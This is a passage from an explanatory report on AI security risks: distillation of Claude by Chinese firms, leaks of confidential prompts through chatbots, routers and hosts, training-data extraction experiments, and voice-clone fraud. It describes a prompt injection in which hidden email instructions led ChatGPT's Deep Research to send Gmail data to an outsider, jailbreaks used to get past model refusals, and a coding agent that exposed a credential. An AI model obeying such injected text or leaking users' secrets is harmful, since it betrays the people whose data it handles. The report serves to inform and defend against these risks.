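Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its findings to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It published totals, a description of its methods and one sample prompt that approximates the real ones. Outsiders cannot use these to confirm that an account belonged to a DeepSeek researcher or that an exchange went into a training set. Anthropic has good reasons to withhold the usage records, since publishing them would expose customers' data and teach distillers how to avoid detection, but an independent auditor could examine a sample in private.

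Three agencies wrote the advisory, but it adds less independent support than that number suggests. It includes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and the trick of asking a model to imagine its reasoning, both of which Anthropic had already reported. Readers cannot tell whether the agencies confirmed these claims from their own intelligence or took them from Anthropic.

Users have found that some Chinese models claim to be Claude, which is some evidence of copying. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's outputs, in which such phrases appear regularly. He is probably right in many cases, but Claude's answers are also widespread on the public web, and a developer could pick some up there without querying Claude.

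It is even harder to measure how much distillation has helped. CNAS, which considers it a serious threat, concedes that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding and science, where answers may be easiest to distill, but Chinese companies may also have focused on those subjects because they are useful.

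CNAS argues that successful firms in a fiercely competitive market would not spend so much on distillation unless it worked. This is reasonable evidence that distillation helps, but weak support for the agencies' stronger claim that it is the "critical core" of Chinese development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can collect billions of tokens from Claude and still get most of its model's ability from pre-training and its own research.

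American officials have also been careful in describing how good the copies are. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. A model can score about as well as the original on a few tests and still fail at much of what the original can do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on the day of the advisory and said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models.

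### China's reply and the question of theft

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day as groundless and without legal basis. It called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry added that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

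The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the agencies themselves call it legitimate and useful. But the ministry also says that China's open models are available to companies everywhere, so an American developer who distills one normally has permission. This weakens its comparison with American companies, because Anthropic never gave DeepSeek permission to use Claude.

The ministry also complains that American companies abuse their market power by putting "overly broad geographic restrictions" into their user agreements, according to *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On this view, the breach matters less because the terms were unfair. But this argument is about whether Chinese companies should have had access, and it doesn't address the claim that they used fraudulent accounts to get it.

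A second Global Times article, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, objects that the agencies provided no evidence. That is an exaggeration, since the lists of models and techniques are at least specific enough to contain mistakes. But the agencies published no records that would let a reader confirm the lists.

The charge of double standards is strongest where American companies have done similar things without permission. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, according to an OpenAI statement reported in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The agencies list xAI's Grok among the victims. Music publishers are suing Anthropic, alleging that it copied song lyrics to train Claude, which the company defends as fair use. These disputes involve different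 laws and don't excuse the use of fraudulent accounts, but they make it harder for American developers to argue that nobody may learn from another's work without consent.

Whether distillation amounts to theft depends on what the distiller took and how. Using a false identity to get around a provider's restrictions breaches its terms and may be fraud. Theft of trade secrets is harder to argue, because a provider sells its model's answers to millions of customers and can hardly claim that each one is secret. Hidden reasoning is more likely to count as a trade secret, since the provider withholds it. But DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to make up the reasoning behind an answer, which may differ from the reasoning that Anthropic conceals.

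Economic espionage would be even harder to prove, as Ding's acquittal on those counts suggests. The agencies have publicly claimed only that Beijing probably knew what the six companies were doing.

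## Reported cases of confidential documents entered into chatbots

Anthropic could describe DeepSeek's prompts in detail because a provider can normally read what its customers send. That includes confidential documents that employees paste into a chatbot, though they may not think of this as disclosure.

According to the DGSI's leaflet of December 2025, some employees at a French multinational of strategic importance regularly translated confidential documents with a consumer AI tool made by a foreign firm, without their managers' approval. After the IT director learned of this, the company told staff to use an AI tool it had bought, and set up a working group to write rules.

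The DGSI concluded that entering internal information into such tools creates a serious risk that others will reuse it, but did not report that anyone had reused these documents. It also did not give the contract's terms or say whether the supplier was French, so it is hard to judge how much the paid tool reduced this risk. A paid subscription may stop the provider from training on the documents, but the provider still receives them.

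In the leaflet's second case, an exporter relied on a foreign AI tool to check possible business partners. The DGSI strongly advises against basing decisions on AI results that qualified staff have not verified. The checks could also have revealed the company's plans, because each request told the tool's maker which distributor the company was considering, and a few dozen requests would outline its expansion abroad.

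The best-known early cases occurred at Samsung in 2023. According to Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*, one employee pasted source code from a faulty semiconductor database into ChatGPT and asked for help. Another entered confidential code to find a fix for broken equipment, and a third submitted an entire meeting to get minutes. People tend to need help with new, broken or unfinished material, which is often what a competitor most wants to see.

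In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, according to unnamed officials who spoke to Politico. The Independent relayed their account in *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*. The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off automatic alerts. Senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reviewed the matter in August but have not published the outcome.

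CISA replied that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT under a temporary exception and last used it in mid-July. The agency did not dispute the uploads in the statement The Independent quotes. Lacsina, in *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*, dates the alerts to August, which doesn't fit CISA's account, though the review may have caused the confusion. The department blocked ChatGPT for most employees and had its own chatbot, DHSChat, which keeps data inside federal systems.

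Other public bodies have acted before any known leak. The European Parliament switched off the built-in AI features on its work tablets because its IT department could not guarantee the security of their data, according to a Politico report that Cisco Talos (2026) summarises. China's Ministry of State Security also warns the public about leaks through AI tools, so it evidently sees people in China entering confidential documents into chatbots too.

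### The path of a pasted document

An employee who types into a provider's own chat page sends the text to one company. Many business applications instead use a router, which forwards each prompt to a company that runs the chosen model. The American advisory on distillation calls this kind of service an aggregator. Encryption protects the text between companies, but every router that handles it can read it. A prompt may pass through several routers, and the customer usually selects only the first, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026).

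Researchers tested 28 paid and 400 free routers by sending planted passwords and keys through them, Help Net Security reports. Seventeen of the free routers, about 4 percent, later used Amazon cloud credentials that had passed through them. That count excludes any router that copied documents but did not use the credentials. A company can reduce this risk by dealing directly with the model's developer or by specifying which firms may run the model.

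The provider then commonly stores the text to run the service, watch for abuse or train models. It may keep the text for days, months or indefinitely, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Some providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts and answers. If a provider keeps prompts to detect abuse, its staff may read those its filters flag, so a careful customer also asks who may see them.

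The DGSI's warning about training covers both the free and standard consumer versions of the main tools, but a business contract can forbid training. *Souveraineté IA*, an article on internal investigations by the law firm CMS, recommends such a clause, along with terms on subcontractors, data transfers and incident notification. A document excluded from training can still remain in the provider's logs. The Independent writes that data entered into ChatGPT could reach its nearly one billion users. For training to cause this, the model would have to repeat the document, which only experiments on memorisation can test.

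The law of the provider's country may override some of the contract's protection. The DGSI, in *Risques associés à l’utilisation d’applications et de solutions étrangères dans l’environnement professionnel* (2026), describes a subcontractor working for a large French group on an international project. The subcontractor used a foreign tool for all its communications, however sensitive. The tool stored the exchanges, along with summaries it wrote of them, on servers that the provider and its country's authorities could access from abroad. The DGSI considered the group's industrial processes exposed but did not report that any authority had viewed the data.

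For sensitive data, the service advises companies to use a French host or their own computers. It also warns against foreign tools that don't let a customer choose the hosting separately from the software. This is more useful than only asking where the servers are, because a foreign provider can still control data it stores in France.

Outsiders may also get in through the employee's account. After a user logs in, the browser keeps a session token, a piece of data that proves the login. A thief who copies it can skip the password and any second check. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examines data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, released on Telegram in August 2026. The data contained thousands of valid tokens for major technology and AI providers. Okta sells login security, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The total also does not show how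 many tokens opened a chatbot account, but a thief with a token that did could read every document still in the chat history. Deleting old conversations and setting a short storage period reduce what a thief can find.

Connecting a chatbot to a mailbox or shared folder gives it access to documents that the employee never pasted. Researchers at the security company Radware found that hidden instructions in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research mode send personal data from a connected Gmail account to an outsider. The transfer happened on OpenAI's servers, so the victim's firewall could not detect it, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions*. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. An administrator can limit the damage from similar flaws by connecting only the folders a task requires.

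Users sometimes publish a conversation without realising how far it will spread. Chatbots let them create a link to show a conversation to a colleague, and search engines and web archives can pick up such links. A researcher collected more than 100,000 conversations this way, according to AI Incident Database's *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025). Google had by then stopped listing ChatGPT's links, but copies remained in an archive. Obsidian Security's *Incident Watch* puts the total at 143,000 conversations from several providers and reports that they included identifiers for Amazon cloud keys. Such an identifier is useless without the matching secret key, which makes the find less serious. Employers can avoid the problem if their version of the chatbot lets them turn off public links.

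A company can avoid using an outside provider by running a model on its own computers, which the DGSI also recommends. This removes the risks of foreign storage, training and review, but an intruder in the company's network could still read the prompts.

### An experiment with planted secrets

Customers mostly have to trust a provider's promises. HD Moore of the security company Dragos tested some of these promises between July and November 2026 by sending nearly two million prompts to AI providers. Each prompt contained a unique secret, such as a private web address, a password or a working key to an empty Amazon cloud account. According to Hackaday (2026), Moore sent each secret only once, to a single provider. If anyone later opened the address or tried the key, a person or program must have seen that prompt.

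Intruders broke into at least three companies that run models for others. At one, they copied every request as it arrived. They also stole prompts marked for zero data retention from two of them. A promise not to store prompts gives little protection against an intruder who reads them as they arrive. According to Cybernews, thieves took about 200 Amazon keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests.

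Three companies then disclosed how customers' prompts had got out. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* gives their explanations:

| Company | What went wrong | Period affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a login credential on GitHub, and a third party downloaded stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
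| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that was processing requests | 21 to 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some prompts to the Chinese developer MiniMax | 28 May to 11 November |

ENTER.CO reports that OpenRouter, a widely used router, removed these three companies from its service. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* also reports that OpenRouter removed three companies, but says OpenRouter did not name them. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 connections until they pass new tests.

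Moore's most striking result was that unidentified parties opened the secret addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to MiniMax's models, and in about two thirds of those that asked for no data collection. This happened only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a Reuters story. A customer can therefore use a Chinese model without sending prompts to its developer if the host runs the model itself, though Novita's mistake shows how that can fail. Server location was no guarantee either, since Atlas Cloud, an American reseller, had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep its customers' data out of China.

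MiniMax said an automatic security system had collected the links and opened some of them to look for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the addresses and had stopped the practice. That could explain why a connection in Singapore repeatedly opened links two or three days after Moore sent them. It doesn't explain why one link turned up weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. A security analyst might have shown a suspicious link to colleagues, but MiniMax did not address that incident in its statement, or later attempts to download private collections of code that Moore's prompts had mentioned.

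Dragos sells security services, so its claims deserve the usual caution about vendors, but MiniMax admitted opening links, and three hosting companies disclosed their own exposures. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) adds that the experiment does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations. The experiment also doesn't show how likely a leak is for an employee who uses a large provider's own chat page. Moore recommends going directly to a leading provider as one way to avoid the weaker intermediaries.

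His method detects only people who use what they steal, so it misses a thief who merely reads a draft contract. It also detects programs that open every link, even if no person looks at the prompt. The share of links opened is therefore a poor estimate of how many documents strangers read.

### How common the habit is

Most figures on workplace use come from employees' own reports or employers' monitoring software. TechRound reports that, according to BDI, which assesses the security of AI tools, around 75 percent of employees use AI for work but only 14 percent of organisations have formal AI policies. BDI also says that nearly half of sensitive prompts go through personal accounts. The Independent cites a Gallup poll that found 12 percent of adults used AI daily at work. The 75 and 12 percent figures need not conflict, because many people use a chatbot at work but not every day.

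The figure for sensitive prompts is the most relevant but also the hardest to establish, because someone has to judge which prompts are sensitive and employers usually cannot see what staff type into their own phones. Security companies that publish such figures also benefit when employers worry. BDI's claim makes it plausible that company controls miss many leaks, but it doesn't include the number of documents leaked.

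The router researchers set up deliberately weak relay services on 20 internet domains and 20 internet addresses, then measured the traffic that strangers sent through them. The relays handled about 2 billion tokens, including 440 sessions with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, from 398 projects or computers. The traffic exposed 99 credentials. People who send work through an unknown relay are probably less careful than the average employee, so the rate of exposure would not apply to an ordinary office.

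In 401 of the 440 sessions, the tool could run commands without asking the user each time. Moore points out that an AI agent may send whatever it can read, including passwords, and that an employee who asks it to fix a fault may never know which files it sent. A secret may therefore leak without an employee pasting it, and a survey that asks staff whether they enter confidential documents would miss this. A company can find out more by checking which folders the agent can open and what traffic leaves the computer.

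### What prompts reveal

A finished document shows an outsider what an organisation has decided, while the organisation's prompts may show what it is still considering, what it does not know and how urgently it wants an answer. A company that asks a chatbot to translate a supply contract into Polish and then to summarise Polish labour law has probably revealed to the provider where it plans to build, even if neither request contains a secret.

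A company that suspects its own staff of bribery might use AI to sort emails and contracts during an internal investigation. The law firm CMS warns in its article that the prompts, uploaded files and histories can hold information useful to a foreign authority. That authority might learn of the suspicion before the company has decided whether to report it.

Intelligence agencies have the same problem with their own research. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (Volz, Pager and Barnes, November 2026) reported an intrusion into a system that the CIA and ODNI use to analyse open sources such as social media, satellite images and commercial data. The reports do not describe the system as a chatbot, and officials said the intrusion did not reach classified material. But an intruder who could see the analysts' searches would learn which subjects they were following.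 According to Hackaday, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said this would give "a solid look at U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots".

It is not known who the intruders were or whether they saw any searches. CNN reported early signs that the hack came from China, but it was unclear whether the Chinese government was involved, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*. The intruders may have used ARTEX, an AI-driven hacking tool by a Chinese engineer, according to a Nextgov report cited in IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026). Cybernews reports that thieves in the Dragos experiment also used ARTEX, but anyone can get a copy of the tool, so this doesn't link them to the intruders.

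### Whether leaked prompts have reached an adversary

Reports on the DGSI, Samsung and CISA cases establish, or at least allege, that text reached a chatbot provider, but not that it went any further. None of the cases in this section shows a foreign intelligence service or a competitor obtaining a confidential document that an employee had entered into a chatbot.

Together AI disclosed that a third party had downloaded real prompts from it, and the intruders whom Moore detected almost certainly copied other customers' requests along with his. But nobody has publicly identified the third party or the intruders, or shown what they did with the documents. The intruders' use of the planted keys suggests they wanted access to more computers, which both criminals and spies seek. The link in the Feishu chat is the clearest sign that a prompt's contents reached people in China, but the link was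 bait and contained no company's secrets.

Such leaks may cause harm that the affected company never detects. Google could examine its own network after Ding copied files from it, but a company whose employee used an outside chatbot has no access to the provider's logs. A rival who learned a bid price from a stolen prompt would have good reason to keep quiet, and the losing company might blame its own pricing. That company would probably learn of the leak only if the provider found the intrusion and disclosed it.

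## Experiments on recovering training data from models

If a provider trains a model on a document that a customer pasted in, another customer may later see part of that document in an answer. Since 2020, researchers have tested how much training data they can recover from a model. They have mostly used public text such as web pages and novels, so their results may not apply directly to a company memo.

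### How a model stores a passage

Each adjustment of the weights in training makes the token that came next in the text slightly more probable. Most of the improvement comes from patterns that many texts share. But the model's error on any single passage is lowest when it predicts the exact wording, and repeated adjustments can lead it to memorize the passage.

A model is likely to reproduce a long passage only if it assigns a probability close to 100 percent to every token, because the probability of the whole passage is the product of the token probabilities. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 99 percent, the model will write the passage about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent of the time if each has a probability of 90 percent.

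*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two tests for memorisation. A passage is "discoverably" memorised if the model, given the true opening, continues with the exact original text. It is "extractably" memorised if an attacker without the training data can write a prompt that makes the model produce it. A rival could try the first method only if they had already seen part of the text, such as the first page of a memo.

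Membership inference is a more modest attack that aims only to determine whether a given text was in the training set. The attacker already has the text, so the result doesn't reveal its contents. Researchers usually score these attacks by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the set. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

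### From GPT-2 to commercial chatbots

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They generated 600,000 samples and ranked them in several ways, for example by looking for text that GPT-2 rated as very predictable but a file-compression program could hardly shorten. They picked 1,800 promising samples, and OpenAI helped check them against the training data. Of these, 604 contained memorised text, including 16 with private individuals' contact details.

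Some of the strings came from a single web page, but the page repeated each of them at least ten times. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 for about 12 passes over its data, so the model was trained on even the least repeated string around 120 times. In a separate test with web addresses from one page, GPT-2 produced every address that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested ChatGPT, which at first seemed to emit almost no training data. They then found a way to make it drop its chat style, after which it emitted training data 150 times more often. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 examples. They counted only runs of at least 50 tokens that matched a nine-terabyte collection of web text, so their check could confirm only text that was already public and would have missed a private memo.

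Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a sentence or so from the beginning and then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter novel, their best runs gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests | Jailbreak needed to start |
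|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter, so the 4 percent figure partly reflects the refusals. The settings differed between models, so the results can't be used to rank the four.

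The novel is also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that an open model had already memorised heavily, yet most of their experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less. They recovered none of the control, a novel published after the models were trained. The providers have since released newer models, and these percentages may not apply to them.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can reproduce passages from a book when the prompt contains none of its text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of other books. After fine-tuning only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models reproduced passages by more than 30 unrelated authors, with single runs of over 460 words. A spy who knows roughly what a training document is about might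 therefore be able to recover text from it without knowing how it begins.

Their headline figure, up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, is less impressive than it sounds because it combines 100 attempts per excerpt and counts any match of five words or more. Models trained on one author and tested on another covered 49 percent of the text on average, but more than three quarters of that was matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6 percent came from runs of at least 50 words. For some books, though, the long runs alone covered much of the text, including 69 percent of *Coraline* with GPT-4o.

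Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had produced no run longer than 26 words. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 405B, where they could compare the model before and after it was trained to behave as an assistant. That training had hidden the books without removing them, so a chatbot that declines to recite a document may still have it stored.

### Telling memory from a good guess

A capable model can write a common phrase without having memorised any particular document. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this with OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. Given the opening of a Wikipedia passage from the training set, the model produced the next ten tokens exactly in 7.5 percent of cases. It did the same in 1.8 percent of cases with comparable passages from outside the set, so about a quarter of the apparent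 memorisation was ordinary prediction.

The comparison also shows that text can count as memorised even if nobody could query the model often enough to obtain it. For Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage from a book could qualify when the model's probability of generating it was as low as 10⁻²⁷, because comparable unseen text had an even lower probability. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve "extractable" for text that an attacker is almost certain to get within a realistic number of queries.

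Standard wording can also make it hard to tell whether a model was trained on a particular document. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised sequences from the training data of a small OLMo model and trained it again. The new model could still complete a significant fraction of them. Many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate, and similar versions presumably remained in the data. A company that sees its own confidentiality clause in a chatbot's answer should therefore not conclude that the provider trained on its contract.

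### Repetition, size and a known opening

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more training text when the model is larger, when the data contains more copies of the text, and when the prompt includes a longer opening from it. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) reports that models generate a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy.

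The cleanest test of repetition comes from Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*. They trained models from scratch and randomly chose which texts to insert and how often, so a text's popularity or simplicity could not distort the result. The table gives the AUC of the best of four membership attacks on their largest model, with 8 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens:

| Copies in the training data | Book passages | Biographies | Test questions |
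|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a text appears only once in the training data, an attacker who already has the text can barely tell whether the model was trained on it. Stronger attacks help little. Those tested by Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* had an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works only on many documents together. This makes it more useful to a company that suspects a provider of training on its whole archive than to a spy interested in one file.

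How easily a text can be recovered also depends on when it appears in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. Texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to recover than texts spread over the whole run. With a larger training set, the model also memorized each text less strongly.

### One memo and one password

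The results with single copies suggest that if an employee pastes a two-page memo about a planned acquisition into a chatbot, and the provider includes it once in the training data, nobody will get the memo back word for word. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) goes further and argues that the danger from verbatim recall of pre-training data is overstated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times.

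This is probably right for most memos, but less certain for some. Frontier models have far more than 8 billion weights, and larger models need fewer copies of a text to memorize it. Providers would normally use customers' prompts in fine-tuning, which comes late in training and involves much less data, and they may train on that data several times. The data may also include texts similar to the memo, because staff paste in drafts, translations and emails about the same deal. Wei and colleagues found that models could learn personal details from differently worded biographies. An attacker who knew only the person's name was better at recovering those details when the model had trained on many versions of a biography than when it had trained on exact copies.

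*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) is the closest experiment to the memo's case, a general chatbot trained on customers' prompts. It examined the extraction of training data from bots that carry out tasks for users. These bots learn to predict a structured record of the dialogue, not its raw wording, so an attacker would try to extract details such as a name or a date. A general chatbot trained on customers' prompts also learns the wording, so the experiment is only a rough guide to the memo's case.

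A password copied into hundreds of files is at far greater risk, as is a project code name in the footer of every document. At 64 copies, the membership attacks were almost perfect, and GPT-2 memorised random strings as well as prose.

The attacker can also check a password by trying it, but usually has nothing to check a memo against. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote pages with the right characters and a similar plot, but no passage matched the book for long enough to count as a copy. A rival who asks a model about an acquisition could likewise get a convincing memo with an invented price.

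### Defences and their costs

Removing duplicates from the training data is the obvious first step. Kandpal and colleagues found that it made models considerably more secure, and it saves the developer computing time on repeated text. But OpenAI had already removed duplicate pages from GPT-2's data, and repeats within a page remained. Reworded versions of a memo are also harder to catch. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication is not enough to protect bank passwords or medical records, which developers should keep out of training altogether.

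Filters can remove some secrets before training. A program can recognise the format of an access key or a card number, but a sentence about an acquisition looks like any other business prose. A stricter filter would catch more secrets but also remove more useful text.

Developers can also leave selected tokens out of the error calculation during training so that a model doesn't learn unbroken passages. The Apertus open models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, were trained this way. *Apertus* (2025) reports that their verbatim recall stayed at the level for unseen text even after 128 exposures to a passage. The test measured only wording, so the models may still have learned the facts.

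Providers can check a model's outputs after training. A guard against reciting copyrighted works sometimes stopped Gemini's interface from returning text, but Ahmed and colleagues found settings that largely avoided this. A provider can compare answers with published novels. To block a customer's memo this way, it would have to keep a copy or fingerprint of the memo, and a paraphrase would still get through.

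Deleting a text from a finished model is harder still. Wei and colleagues tried three "unlearning" methods, and all three also damaged the model's memory of similar texts it was supposed to keep.

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible resulting models,

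Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one training record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. An attacker who studies the model can therefore learn little about whether that record was included, and still less about what it contained. Developers achieve this by limiting how much each record can change the weights and by adding random noise.

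A small ε means strong protection. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10. *Differentially Private Language Models for Secure Data Sharing* (2022) notes that some early language models performed well only at ε = 100 or more. At ε = 100, the factor has 44 digits and the guarantee is practically meaningless. Later work succeeded with stricter limits.

The definition of a record matters as much as ε. If each document is a record and a secret occurs in ten of them, a respectable ε of 1 becomes an ε of 10 for that secret. To protect a business customer, a provider should treat all of the customer's prompts as one record, which requires more noise.

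The noise usually makes the model less accurate, and training takes longer. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a model trained this way from start to finish, but the model has only 1 billion weights. The paper also warns that private fine-tuning leaves the pre-training data exposed. This is less of a problem for customers' prompts, because a provider that uses them only in fine-tuning could protect them at that stage.

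### Could a chatbot repeat one firm's secrets to another?

The experiments make the warning credible in principle. Commercial models have stored long texts from their training data, and training a model to refuse to reproduce these texts does not remove them. Recovering them can cost a few dollars. A provider that trains on users' prompts without precautions runs a real risk of exposing a secret that appears in many of them.

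These experiments give only weak evidence that a document could be recovered from a model after one employee pastes it once. None of them recovered a customer's prompt from a commercial chatbot, and the controlled tests with single copies suggest that recovery is unlikely. The provider's stored logs, which hold the complete document in readable form, are a much better target for a thief than the model's weights.

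A company could test the risk by adapting Moore's experiment with planted secrets. It would enter invented facts under an ordinary consumer account, wait for the provider's next models and ask them about those facts. If a model reproduced the facts, and nobody had published them in the meantime, that would be strong evidence that the provider had trained it on the account's data. A failure to reproduce them would be less conclusive, because GPT-4o seemed not to have retained the novels it was trained on until Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it.

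## Impersonation by cloned voice in real cases and listening tests

Recovering a memo from a trained model is difficult and uncertain. A thief may have more success phoning someone who has the memo and impersonating their manager with a cloned voice. Fraudsters have taken millions from companies with calls like this, but there is much less evidence that spies use them.

### How software copies a voice

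Engineers could make a recording of one person sound like someone else some 65 years before today's AI systems, according to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023). Current systems sound far more natural and need very little audio.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes the two parts of a voice-cloning system. An encoder turns a sample of someone's speech into a list of numbers that describes the voice. A decoder uses the list to make new speech sound like that person. It can read out a text, or replace the voice in another recording while keeping the words. The system has already learned from many other speakers, so it needs no new training for each person it imitates.

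Similar lists of numbers let a program measure how alike two voices are. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a program that describes each voice with 192 numbers. If a and b are the lists for two voices, their similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. Barrington and colleagues used this measure to pair each of 220 speakers with the most similar of the others. The average similarity of these pairs was 0.6.

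A few seconds of speech can be enough to clone a voice. The security company McAfee claims that three seconds gives an 85 percent "voice match", a figure repeated in ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do*, but it is unclear how many colleagues such a clone would fool. The minimum hardly matters for senior managers, because plenty of their speech is online in conference talks, podcasts and webinars.

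Software can now also change an attacker's voice during a call, so the attacker can answer unexpected questions. This would be hard with a clone that could only read out prepared sentences.

Voice cloning is also cheap. ElevenLabs, the commercial service that Barrington and colleagues tested, offered it from $5 a month. A magician received $150 for faking President Biden's voice in a 2024 message that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in a primary. When Consumer Reports examined six cloning services in March 2025, four of them, including ElevenLabs, had no technical way to confirm that the speaker had agreed to be cloned, according to BGR's *AI Voice Cloning Apps Should Terrify You*. The testers bypassed the protection at the other two.

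### Frauds that ask for money

In one of the best-known cases, from 2024, an employee of the British engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what seemed to be senior colleagues. They were fakes, and the employee made 15 transfers totalling £20 million, ITPro reports.

US prosecutors describe a much larger operation in an indictment unsealed in November 2026. They accuse Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of stealing more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. According to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story, the three allegedly targeted thousands of companies and often approached the accounting department. An employee would get an email in the chief executive's name, asking for help with a confidential transaction. In a follow-up call, AI imitated the executive's voice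 and sometimes face. The fake executive then referred the employee to an impostor posing as a lawyer at a major firm, who told the employee where to send the money.

Soall allegedly played most of the British lawyers, using a handwritten script. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) reports that the script included lines to keep victims from discussing the calls with colleagues. An employee who has never spoken to a particular lawyer has no voice to compare, so a good actor may be enough for that role. Cloning is more useful for imitating a boss whose voice the employee knows.

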